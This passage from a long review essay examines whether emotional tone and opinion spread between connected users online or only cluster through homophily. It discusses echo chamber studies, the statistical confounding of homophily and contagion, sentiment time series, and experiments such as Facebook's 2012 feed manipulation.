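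Connected Twitter users write in a similar tone, probably more similar than the network's shape or chance would produce, but it is unknown how much of the 0.44 reflects mood. Engagement-based ranking did not cause the clustering that the two older studies found in 2008 and 2009, because Twitter had not yet introduced its ranked timeline.

### Opinion across ties

Researchers have studied clustering by opinion far more than clustering by mood. Cinelli and colleagues' *The echo chamber effect on social media* (2021) compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and the smaller network Gab, estimating each user's leaning from the content they posted. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* that the study found segregated communities on Facebook, where users saw little from the other side, especially compared with Reddit users.

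A comparison like this can't show why the communities are segregated. Mosleh and colleagues (2021) tested one explanation in a field experiment on Twitter. Their automated accounts followed real users, who were more likely to follow back an account that shared their party. Because the researchers decided which accounts approached which users, a shared workplace or hobby can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that people choose politically similar contacts, beyond the baseline homophily that comes from who is available. However, the experiment tested party labels, and people who prefer contacts from their own party may not also prefer contacts who share their mood.

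In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow the range of opinion is around a typical user, borrowing the idea of a cut-off from the bounded confidence models. They scored users' opinions from 0 to 1 and, for each user, subtracted the lowest score from the highest among the people that user replied to or followed. Someone whose contacts score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a range of 0.3.

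The data were replies from a Reddit politics forum, replies to Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, and Twitter follower networks for six contentious American topics. Replacing each user's contacts with the same number of randomly chosen ones widened the ranges by about 0.6 standard deviations in both sets of replies. The average distance between users and their contacts grew less, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

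A second, stricter null model drew random contacts from an interval as wide as the user's real range, so it tested only whether real contacts were closer to the user than chance would place them within a range of that width. On the Reddit forum, real contacts were closer on average for 55 to 58% of users in each of 24 months, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the follower networks, the figure was generally above 60%.

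Luan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to tie strength, since following someone is a more lasting commitment than replying to them. That may be right, but their follower networks also covered more polarized topics, and they inferred opinions there from the links users shared, not the text of their posts. Replies across the political divide can also be hostile.

The paper does not claim that users' opinions moved. It mentions an earlier analysis of the same Reddit data that looked for the gradual averaging that bounded confidence models predict and found only limited support for it. On that forum, at least, there is better evidence that people choose whom they talk to than that they come to agree with those people.

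### The dispute over how common echo chambers are

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 quantitative studies of echo chambers on social media and counted 69 that support the idea, 34 with mixed results and 25 that find little or no support. Differences in method explain much of the disagreement.

Seventy-eight of the studies in the review analysed data from platforms, usually as a network. A typical study uses software to find groups of users who mostly interact with each other, then checks whether each group shares an opinion. These studies tend to find echo chambers, while surveys tend not to. Of the 20 surveys in the review, 17 asked about social media in general or about everything people read and watch.

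Someone who gets 80% of her political posts from her own side might also watch the evening news on television. A network study would place her in a like-minded cluster, but in a survey she would truthfully report coming across opposing views. The two results are compatible because the network study covers only her ties on one platform, while the survey covers what reaches her from all sources.

Sampling widens the gap between the findings of network studies and surveys. Network researchers have often studied communities that were likely to be segregated, such as opponents of vaccination, or periods when segregation was likely, such as elections. Platform data also overrepresent people who post a lot. Surveys reach people who post less, but rely on respondents' memory of what they saw.

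Results differ even between two networks of the same people. A study of Catalan parliamentarians found segregation in their Twitter network of relations but not in their retweets. On the Chinese platform Weibo, another study found that reposting was associated with polarization and commenting with consensus. Studies of Reddit have mostly found little sign of echo chambers, with partial exceptions such as r/MensRights, where Törnberg tested his exit rule. A study of the video platforms TikTok, Douyin and Bilibili found that their feeds encouraged selective exposure and homophily, though cultural differences could weaken the effect. Few other studies in the review covered short video, and most concerned Twitter or Facebook.

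Clustering also varies by country, as researchers found segregated follower networks on Twitter in Hungary but not in Poland. Echo chambers around Brexit were strongly linked to geography and offline communities, which suggests that some online clusters reflect groups that already existed offline.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the findings as a whole support the echo chamber hypothesis. But a count of studies can't show how many users are in echo chambers, and Hartmann's team acknowledges that journals may be more likely to publish positive results. It is safer to conclude that like-minded clusters are common among politically active users of Twitter and Facebook, but that few people seem to get all their information inside one. Only eight of the studies focused on emotions, personality or other psychological traits, so the dispute has little to do with emotional tone.

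### Why clustering cannot show influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Joey jumps and his friend Ian does too, Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because a shared taste for thrills led them both to ride roller-coasters, where they met. Or the bridge may be collapsing, which gives them both a reason to jump. Stopping Joey would stop Ian only if Ian jumped because Joey did.

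To see why observation has such trouble telling these apart, draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For tone, it has these arrows:

- from each person's hidden traits to their own tone in every week;
- from each person's tone in one week to their own tone in the next;
- from both people's hidden traits to whether they are friends;
- from Joey's tone last week to Ian's tone this week, if they are friends. This arrow is contagion.

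If the last arrow is removed, so that neither friend's tone affects the other's, Joey's tone last week still predicts Ian's tone this week. Joey's tone is a clue to Joey's traits, which are a clue to Ian's traits because the two are friends, and Ian's traits affect Ian's tone. The link between their traits exists only because the researcher is looking at friends. If Joey and Ian were strangers picked at random, Joey's traits would be no guide to Ian's.

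The following example uses invented numbers. Half of a platform's users are students and half have jobs, but the researcher doesn't know who is in which group. In 90% of friendships, both people are in the same group. Users don't influence each other. Everyone writes at a tone of 6, except that students drop to 4 in the week of their exams. Half of the students, chosen at random, have exams in week 2, and the rest have them in week 3.

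If the mood of a user's friend drops in week 2, the friend must be a student. The user then has a 90% chance of being a student and a 45% chance of having exams in week 3. If the friend's mood does not drop in week 2, the friend has only a one in three chance of being a student, and the chance that the user's mood drops in week 3 is about 18%. Low mood seems to spread from one friend to another a week later.

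Controlling for the user's own earlier tone, a common precaution, worsens the bias here. Among users who had not dropped in week 2, the chance of dropping in week 3 is 82% if the friend had dropped and 22% if not. The false effect would disappear if the researcher compared students only with students, because a student's exam date is unrelated to a friend's. Shalizi and Thomas show that, in general, a researcher cannot measure contagion without observing either the hidden traits that affect behaviour or those that affect friendship, unless they make strong assumptions about the form of the effects.

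The effects of copying can also be mistaken for the effects of a shared trait. In another of their simulations, people belong to one of two social types and mostly know others of their own type. Each person starts with a choice made by coin flip, and then people copy randomly chosen neighbours. After a few hundred steps, type predicts choice, although type has no effect on it. In one run the association later reversed. If tone spread like this, an online group of retirees might become gloomier than a group of students by chance, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to age.

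### The reflection problem

A related problem arises when researchers compare whole groups instead of pairs of friends. As Shalizi and Thomas recount, the economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 that, without strong assumptions, researchers generally cannot tell how far people's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group, and sometimes they cannot tell even with such assumptions. This is known as the reflection problem because the group's average reflects the behaviour of its members.

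A simple linear version shows where the trouble lies. Suppose that a member's tone depends on their own age, the average age of their group and the average tone of their group:

tone = a + d × own age + c × group's average age + b × group's average tone.

Here b is influence, and c covers anything else about being in an older group, such as the topics it discusses. Averaging this equation over a large group gives the group's average tone in terms of its average age alone. Putting that back into the equation gives

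tone = a/(1 − b) + d × own age + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)] × group's average age.

Researchers can work out d and the value of the whole bracket from data on age and tone, but not b and c separately. If both d and the bracket equal 1, for example, b could be 0 and c could be 1, which means no influence at all. The data would fit equally well if b were 0.5 and c were 0, which means that members move half a point for every point the group's average moves.

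Data on who is friends with whom is not enough to solve this, even though a user's friends are not the whole group. Hidden homophily is then an obstacle, as it was with the students.

### Attempts to separate homophily from contagion

Experiments avoid the problem by changing what users see, and some researchers look for natural experiments, such as rain in a friend's city. Those who have only a record of ties and posts must rely on an assumption instead.

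By Shalizi and Thomas's account, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) followed the adoption of an online service among users of an instant messenger. They used 46 measurements of each user's personal and network characteristics to estimate how likely that user was to have a friend who had adopted the service. They then paired users with similar estimated chances, only one of whom actually had such a friend. If the two users are otherwise alike in everything relevant, any extra adoption by the user with the friend comes from influence.

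Matching therefore assumes that researchers have measured everything that affects both friendship and adoption. In the invented example, matching on occupation would remove the false contagion, but matching on age would probably remove only part of it, and the rest would be mistaken for influence. When the remaining homophily also makes friends more alike, a matched estimate is best read as an upper limit on influence.

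Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, whose studies of obesity (2007) and happiness (2008) started much of this debate, used the direction of friendships to separate influence from common causes. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. A common cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both of them and so produce the same association in both directions. Christakis and Fowler found a stronger association from the named friend to the person who did the naming, and took this as a sign of influence.

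Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on a simulated network of 400 people who did not influence one another. People were more likely to know others with a similar hidden trait, and each named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring those whose trait was near the middle of the range. The trait had a nonlinear effect on an outcome. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend's estimated effect on the person who named them was larger than the estimated effect in the opposite direction. An unbiased test would give about 50%.

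Christakis and Fowler's defence fails if the people who get named differ in some hidden trait from those who name them and that trait's relation to the outcome is also nonlinear. The first condition is hard to dismiss on Twitter, where Bollen and colleagues found that popular users write happier posts than others.

Elwert and Christakis (2008) added a third person who resembles Ian as much as Joey does but can't influence him. If Ian's behaviour follows Joey's more closely than this third person's, the difference is presumably due to influence. On a platform, the third person might be someone the user follows but has muted. The comparison assumes equal homophily in both relationships, but people may well mute others because of their tone.

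A more ambitious reply uses the network to recover the hidden traits. In the invented example, students mostly befriend students, so a map of all friendships would show two dense clusters. A researcher could compare users within each cluster without ever learning what the clusters have in common. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, work out when this succeeds. They first estimate each person's location in the network, either as membership of a cluster or as a point in a space where nearby people are more likely to connect. They then fit

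next tone = a + b × own tone + β × sum of friends' tones + γ × estimated location,

where β is the strength of influence. They prove that the error in β from hidden homophily shrinks towards zero as the network grows. If the network consists of clusters, it shrinks exponentially fast.

The proof assumes that the network formed exactly according to one of the two standard models, and that the researcher knows which one, along with details such as the number of clusters. It also assumes that ties stay fixed during the study, and that any lasting trait that affects tone is either fully captured by location or unrelated to it. If students' exam dates depended on their faculty and friends tended to share a faculty, two clusters would no longer be enough. Shalizi and McFowland acknowledge these limits and add that the error can still be large in any finite network.

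The method also assumes that tone can pass between any two connected users. With a ranked feed, however, a user may follow someone for a year and see hardly any of their posts, so β would reflect both the strength of influence and the algorithm's choice of which posts to show.

Pham and Sewell (2024), in *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation*, extend the idea to data from a single point in time. Researchers usually analyze such data with the network autocorrelation model, which explains each person's outcome by their observed traits and their friends' outcomes. Its estimate of influence is valid only if nothing unobserved affects both outcome and ties. Pham and Sewell add unobserved traits to the model and, because the exact values are unknown, average over those that are plausible given the network. They report that models that leave out hidden homophily can grossly overestimate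 influence.

With one snapshot, they have to assume that the network stopped changing some time ago while people continued to influence one another, and that random changes in each person's outcome eventually die away, leaving only measurement error. These assumptions might suit a stable habit such as physical activity, which is their own example. The assumptions suit mood badly, because people keep having good and bad weeks for reasons of their own, and users of most platforms keep following and unfollowing one another.

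## Observed sentiment over time in online communities

If members of online groups drift towards a common tone, records of their posts over months or years should show it. Researchers have collected many such records, from chat channels in 2006 to Austrian platforms during the COVID-19 pandemic. In most of them, a community has a characteristic tone and returns to it within days or weeks after events disrupt it. This pattern does not establish whether the members become more alike over time.

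### Eighteen communities on Twitter

Charlton, Singleton and Greetham (2016), in *In the mood*, followed 18 groups of Twitter users from autumn 2014 to early 2015. They started from one user, added everyone that user had recently mentioned, then everyone those people had mentioned, and continued until they had 669,191 users. They then used three algorithms to search the network of mentions for groups whose members talked more to each other than to outsiders, which produced 98,078 candidates. They picked 18 with between 22 and 2,543 members. Their topics included nursing, weddings, dogs, Scottish politics and the disappearance of Madeleine McCann.

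Three programs scored the tone of the tweets: a marketing company's unpublished algorithm, SentiStrength and the word-counting program LIWC. Their scores correlated only moderately on single tweets (0.52 to 0.59) but much more strongly on community averages (0.93 to 0.985).

Charlton and colleagues then compared each community's average sentiment over 28 days in autumn with its average over 28 days in February. Across the 18 communities, the two averages correlated at 0.982 with both the company's algorithm and SentiStrength, and at 0.960 with LIWC. The communities that were more positive in autumn were generally still more positive in February. But a community's average can stay steady while its members' sentiment converges, as happened among the gardeners.

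In 16 of the 18 communities, sentiment moved slightly closer to 0.4, near the middle of the company's scale of −25 to 25. One would expect the opposite from echo chambers that grow more extreme. Charlton and colleagues suggest that events stir up strong feelings, which then fade, but they also warn about regression to the mean. A community picked for its extreme score has probably just had an unusual month, and its next score will tend to be less extreme whatever its members do.

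The researchers had picked five of the 18 communities partly for their extreme autumn scores, and all five became more moderate. Eleven of the other 13 moved the same way, so the choice of those five can't fully explain the pattern. However, the 0.4 came from a line fitted to the same data, and the strength of the pattern depended on the software used to score sentiment. The correlation between a community's starting point and its later change was −0.71 with the company's algorithm, −0.59 with SentiStrength and −0.32 with LIWC.

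Sentiment varied much more from day to day. In a community that discussed Indian politics, the researchers marked five peaks and troughs and read the tweets from those days. The events they found were India's Mars probe entering orbit, the start of Diwali, a terrorist attack in Peshawar, New Year's Day and the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. All five are common shocks, but because the researchers started from the peaks and troughs, their search can't show how many comparable events had no visible effect on sentiment.

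Three of the communities kept all their members until February, and the other 15 lost an average of 18.6%. Communities with a more negative tone in autumn lost more members, with a correlation of −0.60 between SentiStrength score and loss. If this holds generally, a platform's average tone could rise over the years simply because its more negative communities lose members faster. The result doesn't show that the more negative members of each community were the ones who left.

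### A contagion model fitted to 28 friends

Charlton and colleagues also built a model in which sentiment spreads, and fitted it to a community of 28 friends. Each simulated user has a baseline, set to the real user's average sentiment. At each step, the user's sentiment either resets to this baseline, with a fixed probability, or changes by

c × (S − n)

for every message received. S is the sentiment of the message, n is the community's average and c is the contagion factor. If c is 0.2, a message 5 points above the average lifts its reader by 1 point. Users write at their current sentiment plus some random noise.

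| Scoring program | Contagion factor | Reset probability | Average daily sentiment, real and simulated | Standard deviation of daily sentiment, real and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's algorithm | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.479, 0.469 | 0.160, 0.161 |
| SentiStrength | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.325, 0.320 | 0.101, 0.097 |
| LIWC | 0.1 | 0.15 | 3.24, 3.17 | 0.971, 0.932 |

The fit is close, but the researchers had tuned the model to match these same numbers, along with how often each user posted. The tuning could have produced a contagion factor of zero and did not, which is mild evidence for contagion, but they don't report how much worse the model would fit without it. A more serious problem is that the model doesn't include outside events. If bad news upset all 28 friends on the same day, the model could reproduce that only through noise or contagion, so some of the fitted contagion may be a shared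 reaction to news.

Even at face value, this contagion is brief. The simulation takes 1,536 steps a day, each lasting just under a minute. With a reset probability of 0.03, users return to their baseline after about half an hour on average, and with 0.13 or 0.15 after six or seven minutes. Charlton and colleagues included the resets because they had observed that a user's unusually high or low sentiment did not carry over to the next day. The baselines never move, like Friedkin and Johnsen's anchors, so the model can't represent people who gradually take on a new usual tone.

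The average can still shift if the network changes. When the researchers simulated adding a talkative newcomer of average tone, the community's sentiment rose if the newcomer befriended the three most positive users and fell if the newcomer befriended the three most negative. The researchers did not check this prediction against a real newcomer.

### Runs of similar posts

In *Collective emotions online and their influence on community life*, Chmiel, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2011) classified about four million comments from BBC message boards, the news site Digg and a collection of blogs as negative, neutral or positive. They counted runs of consecutive comments with the same tone. If every comment were independent of the one before, a run would reach at least n comments with probability pⁿ⁻¹, where p is the share of all comments with that tone.

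Long runs of comments with the same sentiment were far more common than they would be if each comment's sentiment were independent of the others. The BBC boards had 91 negative runs of 25 comments, compared with an expected 6, and Digg had 57 positive runs of 11 comments, compared with an expected 2. The longer a run had lasted, the more likely it was to continue, up to about 20 comments. Chmiel and colleagues conclude that participants affect each other's emotions.

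Differences between threads could produce the same pattern. Suppose commenters don't influence each other, but 80% of comments are negative in half of all threads, where the subject is grim, and 40% are negative in the other half. Overall, 60% of comments are negative. If all threads were alike, ten comments in a row would be negative 0.6% of the time, but with this mix they are all negative 5.4% of the time. The chance that the next comment is negative also rises, from 67% after one negative comment to 79% after five, because a longer run makes it more likely that the thread has a grim subject.

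Chmiel and colleagues also shuffled the comments from sample discussions, and the runs of comments with the same tone became clearly shorter. This is better evidence, since shuffling a discussion keeps its mix of tones and changes only their order. It still doesn't isolate influence, because a change of subject during a discussion could also produce runs.

The BBC threads also showed apparent convergence. Long threads started out more negative than short ones, but threads of all lengths ended at about −0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers suggest that emotion sustains a discussion, which ends when the emotion runs out. If they are right, threads end at a similar level because people lose interest at that point, and the participants need not have settled on a shared tone. The link between early emotion and discussion length did not appear on Digg or in the blogs.

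In *Emotional persistence in online chatting communities*, Garas, Garcia and colleagues (2012) looked for longer-lasting patterns in 2.7 million posts from 20 chat channels, recorded over 42 days in 2006. The shares of positive, neutral and negative posts fluctuated but did not drift. The team measured persistence by estimating the Hurst exponent, H. They subtracted the average from each post's score, kept a running total, divided that total into stretches of equal length and measured how far it deviated from a straight line within each. The deviation grows roughly as Lᴴ, where L is the length of the stretch. H is 0.5 if posts follow one another at random and higher if posts of similar tone tend to come together.

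The channels averaged 0.572, and shuffling their posts removed the persistence. The small difference from 0.5 has a larger effect over many posts. If the same scaling held from single posts upwards, the average of 1,000 consecutive posts would vary about 1.6 times as much as the average of 1,000 independent posts. Most of the nearly 3,000 users with more than 100 posts also showed persistence.

Garas and colleagues attribute the channels' steady tone to social norms, which develop because the same people keep meeting. But regulars who each keep a steady tone may be enough to explain it. For example, if a cheerful regular is online in the evening and a grumpy one in the morning, the channel will have long cheerful and long gloomy stretches even though neither person affects the other.

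### Shocks, cycles and recovery

Over longer periods, the calendar accounts for some of the change in sentiment. *Identifying long-term periodic cycles and memories of collective emotion* (Sano, Takayasu and colleagues, 2019) tracked words for six moods in 3.6 billion Japanese blog articles from 2006 to 2016. Words for fatigue were more common on Mondays and after the spring holidays, and words for tension were more common in April, when the school year begins. After the researchers removed these cycles, most of the largest remaining spikes coincided with earthquakes and typhoons.

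Three other studies have measured how long such a disturbance lasts. *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content* (Bathina, ten Thij and Bollen, 2022) tracked the average tone of tweets from American regions in the path of four hurricanes. *Collective Emotions and Social Resilience in the Digital Traces* (Garcia and Rimé, 2019) followed 62,114 French Twitter users before and after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. *Dashboard of sentiment in Austrian social media during COVID-19* (Pellert, Lasser and colleagues, 2020) counted emotional words on three Austrian platforms.

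| Event | Measure | Time away from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Most sudden disasters in Japan, 2006–2016 (Sano and colleagues) | Mood words in blogs | Up to a week |
| Hurricanes in the United States, 2017–2019 (Bathina and colleagues) | Tone of regional tweets | Often 1 to 2 weeks |
| Paris attacks, 2015 (Garcia and Rimé) | Negative words in tweets | More than a week |
| Earthquake in Japan, March 2011 (Sano and colleagues) | Tension words in blogs | 37 days |
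| COVID-19 in Austria, 2020 (Pellert and colleagues) | Anxiety words on Twitter | More than six weeks |

How long a change in sentiment lasts seems to depend on how long the threat lasts. A typhoon passes, but the 2011 earthquake led to a nuclear accident, and the pandemic brought new case numbers and restrictions every week. In Austria, some changes lasted up to 12 weeks, with people expressing more anxiety but less anger.

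Hurricane Dorian struck the Carolinas, skimmed Florida and never reached Alabama, where President Trump had wrongly said it would hit. Sentiment in tweets fell sharply only in the Carolinas. The Alabama sample had only 2,760 tweets, but the Florida sample was larger than the one from the Carolinas, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why Florida's sentiment barely moved.

Bathina and colleagues also found that sentiment rose above its expected level about eight days after the other three hurricanes made landfall, which they interpreted as emotional resilience. Some of that rebound comes from the method, because the expected level is based on tweets from the same weekday in the previous four weeks, a period that by then includes the storm. The people tweeting may also have changed, since those without electricity can post less.

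Garcia and Rimé argue that emotional contagion prolongs the reaction to a shock, although none of the above requires contagion. Their time-series model makes each day's score depend on the previous day's score, multiplied by a number φ (phi), plus a single shock on the day of the attacks. For negative words, φ was 0.57, so a little over half of any deviation carried over to the next day and about a fifth was left after three days. They argue that one person's emotions fade much faster, so people must have kept renewing each other's feelings by talking about the attacks. However, their model leaves out later news, such as the police raid on a flat in Saint-Denis five days after the attacks. A series of such events would also keep φ high.

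Sano and colleagues found that moods stayed correlated for much longer. After they removed the cycles, the correlation between a mood's level on one day and its level τ days later fell roughly as 1/√τ, so it halved each time the gap quadrupled. It took about six months to vanish. This suggests that a country's mood drifts slowly, but individuals needn't stay in the same mood for months. The total of many people's moods can stay correlated for a long time even if the correlation in each person's mood fades fairly quickly, provided that these correlations fade at very different speeds.

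Of these records, Garcia and Rimé's comes closest to what a test of convergence needs, because it covers the same accounts from April 2015 to June 2016. For 49,001 users, they compared people who used more emotional words than usual in the two weeks after the attacks with people who did not. They call the first group high in "emotional synchronization", although the measure compares users with their own past and not with each other. Before the attacks, both groups used social words such as "friend" about equally often. Afterwards, the more emotional group used them more, and the difference lasted for months. The shared shock left people less alike in their use of social words, though the groups were defined by how users reacted to it.

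Garcia and Rimé report daily averages and differences between groups, but not the weekly variance across their users, which they could calculate from the same tweets. None of the other long series, from the chat channels of 2006 to the Austrian platforms of 2020, includes a figure for how the spread of sentiment changed among a fixed set of people. The most recent of these data are from June 2020, so they cannot show how group sentiment has changed under the ranking systems of 2025 and 2026.

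### Activity and negativity on Facebook

Researchers can also look for a group's effect by checking whether its more involved members write differently. Del Vicario, Vivaldo and colleagues (2016), in *Echo Chambers*, analysed about a million comments from 2010 to 2014 on 73 public Facebook pages in Italy, 34 about science and 39 about conspiracy theories. They counted users as members of a community if at least 95% of their comments were on its pages. A classifier trained on 20,000 hand-labelled comments scored each comment as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). In both communities, users who had written more comments had more negative average scores.

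Del Vicario and colleagues describe more active users as shifting faster towards negativity, but their analysis gives each user a single score for the whole period, so it doesn't track how anyone's sentiment changed. Suppose one user left five comments averaging −0.1 and another left 200 averaging −0.4. The second may have become bitter after years in an echo chamber, or may have been just as bitter in the first week and commented so often for that reason. Comparing the two users can't show which explanation is right, but comparing the second user's early comments with their later ones would help.

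The second measure is a user's number of negative comments minus positive ones, averaged over the days the user was active. It has an additional problem because it uses counts instead of shares. Someone whose comments are 60% negative and 40% positive scores 0.2 at one comment a day and 2 at ten. Part of the rise with activity therefore comes from the larger number of comments.

The third measure is an index of sentiment polarization,

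ρ = (N − 2k − h)(N − h)/N²,

where N is the number of a user's comments, k the number of negative ones and h the number of neutral ones. If l is the number of positive comments, the brackets equal l − k and l + k, so the index is (l² − k²)/N². It is 1 when every comment is positive and −1 when every comment is negative. One sentence in the paper has these signs reversed, but a later passage agrees with the formula.

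This index fell with activity among very active science users but tended to rise among very active conspiracy users, which does not fit well with a general trend toward negativity. For whole communities, it fell on busier days among conspiracy users but rose slightly among science users, except when the researchers counted only the most active. Busy days may also be days with upsetting news. Although the paper's subtitle mentions emotional contagion, none of these measures tests whether one user's tone affects another's.

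More involved users are not more negative on every platform. On Twitter, Charlton and colleagues ranked users by how far their messages could travel through chains of mentions over a week. Among the top 500, an average of 11.9% of messages were negative, compared with 14.2% among all users. Reach is a different measure of involvement from the number of comments, but these users were well connected.

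### Newcomers and the language of the group

Adaptation should be easiest to see in new members, because most of the convergence in the worked illustration happens early. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015) discusses several studies of newcomers. In one of them, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and co-authors (2013) followed reviewers in two online beer communities from their first posts onwards. New members began by adopting the community's current language. Later their own language settled while the community's kept changing, so the two gradually diverged. The researchers could also use members' early language to predict how long they would stay.

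In such a community, every newcomer could converge on the group without the group as a whole becoming more uniform, because new people who have not yet adapted keep arriving and veterans keep falling behind. The spread among everyone who posts in a given month might stay the same for years, while the spread among people who joined at the same time would first fall and might later rise again.

These findings concern vocabulary. A reviewer can learn the jargon of beer tasting within weeks without becoming harsher or more generous. Tone may change in the same way, since a group can reward warmth or sarcasm as easily as it rewards the right terms, but that would have to be measured separately.

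Newcomers can also change a community's language. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) examines a community that shared content promoting eating disorders and used altered spellings like those in the title. Newcomers drove the changes in spelling. If they changed its tone in the same way, the gap between newcomers and the group's average could shrink because the average moved towards them, as older members copied them and as newcomers wrote a larger share of the posts.

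## Experiments on exposure to emotional posts

Experiments and natural experiments come closer than records of posts do to showing what people would have written if they had read something else. They have found that what people read affects what they write and how they feel, though most of the effects are small, brief or hard to separate from direct replies.

### What users had just read

Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, tried to detect contagion from observation alone. For one week of September 2014, they reconstructed what 3,800 randomly chosen Twitter users could have read in the hour before each of their tweets. They kept only tweets preceded by at least 20 posts from accounts the user followed, and used the program SentiStrength to label every post negative, neutral or positive.

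For comparison, they pooled every post that any of the users could have read. For each tweet, they drew as many posts from the pool as its author could have read. About 17.3% of the drawn posts were negative. Before users wrote a negative tweet, 21.6% of the posts available to them were negative, 4.3 percentage points more. Before a positive tweet, the share of positive posts was 4.5 points above the pool's. Before a neutral tweet, the mix was almost the same as in the pool.

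Homophily alone could produce gaps of this size. Suppose that users don't influence each other, and that 30% of what half of them write and read is negative, compared with 10% for the other half. Three quarters of all negative tweets then come from the more negative half. On average, 25% of what users read before posting a negative tweet is negative, which is 5 points above the 20% average for all users.

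The study's weakness is that it pools what all users read. Drawing the comparison posts from other hours in the same user's week would have canceled out lasting differences between users, but not common shocks, such as a lost football match, which can upset a user and the accounts they follow within the same hour. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge, citing Shalizi and Thomas, that their design cannot separate contagion from homophily. They also assume that users read everything the accounts they followed had posted in that hour.

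Mittal, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Emotion Contagion on Social Media via Localized Diffusion in Dynamic Graphs*, tried to account for homophily in their estimates. They followed 48 users of a short-video platform for eight weeks and estimated contagion from what the users watched and what they then liked, shared or created. They report that people who watched more negative videos were 23% more prone to contagion. That figure depends heavily on the model, because the sample was small and nothing external changed what the users watched.

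### Rain in other cities

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rainfall as a natural experiment in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*. People's moods do not affect the rain, and rain in Boston does not directly affect the mood of people in Phoenix. If people in Phoenix write gloomier posts on dry days when it is raining in Boston, where their friends live, the friends' posts are a likely reason.

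Coviello and colleagues analysed 1,180 days of Facebook status updates, posted from January 2009 to March 2012 by English-speaking users in the 100 most populous American cities. For each city and day, they calculated the share of posts that contained positive words and the share that contained negative words. They first estimated that a rainy day in a city lowered the number of positive posts there by 1.19% and raised the number of negative posts by 1.16%. They then took only the part of friends' tone that rain could predict, and tested whether it predicted the tone of users in cities that were dry that day. They adjusted for each city's usual tone and for whatever affected the whole country on a given day, so lasting similarity between friends could not produce the result.

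"Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks" estimates that each additional positive post led a user's friends to write 1.75 more positive posts between them, and that each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. Posts of each kind also reduced friends' posts of the other kind. By the same estimates, a rainy day in New York City produced about 1,500 extra negative posts there and about 700 more by friends elsewhere.

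These results depend on what economists call the exclusion restriction, the assumption that rain in a friend's city affects a user only by changing the emotions the friend expresses on Facebook. Coviello and colleagues tested some of the ways this assumption could fail. They restricted the analysis to days without rain in the user's city, which ruled out the effect of the user's own rain. Controlling for posts about the weather hardly changed the estimates. Friends' future weather did not predict what users wrote today, as it might have if the method were picking up slow seasonal trends. But rain may also lead people to stay indoors, spend more time online, phone their friends or cancel a visit. Any of these could change a user's mood without the user reading a gloomy post.

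The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. If friends' posts were as contagious as the original, one extra positive post would lead to 1.75 more, then 3.1, then 5.4, growing without limit. Positive posts on Facebook do not multiply like this whenever the weather improves, so either the chain mostly stops after one step or 1.75 is too high.

Even if the estimate by Coviello and colleagues is correct, it measures whether friends' tone moves together when rain in one city affects the posts of people there. They describe the outcome as greater "global emotional synchrony" and did not examine whether friends' usual tone became more alike. Their method also cannot measure contagion between people in the same city, because they all have the same weather.

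### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), is the most direct test of whether the tone of a feed affects the tone of what its readers write.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments. One withheld some of the friends' posts that contained at least one positive word from participants' feeds, and the other withheld some that contained at least one negative word. Each participant had a fixed probability, between 10% and 90%, that the feed would leave out a given post of the relevant kind each time they opened it. They could still find the post on the friend's own page, and it might appear the next time they looked at the feed. Because 46.8% of posts contained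 positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, each experiment had its own control group, for which the system removed a matching number of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted during the week.

The word-counting program LIWC then calculated the percentages of each person's own words that were positive and negative. The table gives the differences from the control groups, in percentage points.

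| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People therefore moved slightly towards the tone of what was left in their feeds. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each over the week, so when positive posts were withheld, they wrote roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The two larger effects were both 0.02 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with fewer positive posts in the feed would have written less positively than a randomly chosen person from the control group 50.6% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if there were no effect.

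The paper gives an even smaller figure, 0.001 standard deviations, for the rise in negative words when positive posts were missing. This looks like a misplaced decimal point. The reported test statistic, t = 2.71 with about 310,000 people, implies roughly 0.01, and the same conversion reproduces the paper's other three effect sizes. A more important error is in the p-value for the rise in positive words when negative posts were missing. Kramer and colleagues report it as below 0.003, but the t of 2.19 corresponds to about 0.03. They use these crossover effects to argue that people were not simply copying words from their friends, so the evidence for that is weaker than the paper suggests.

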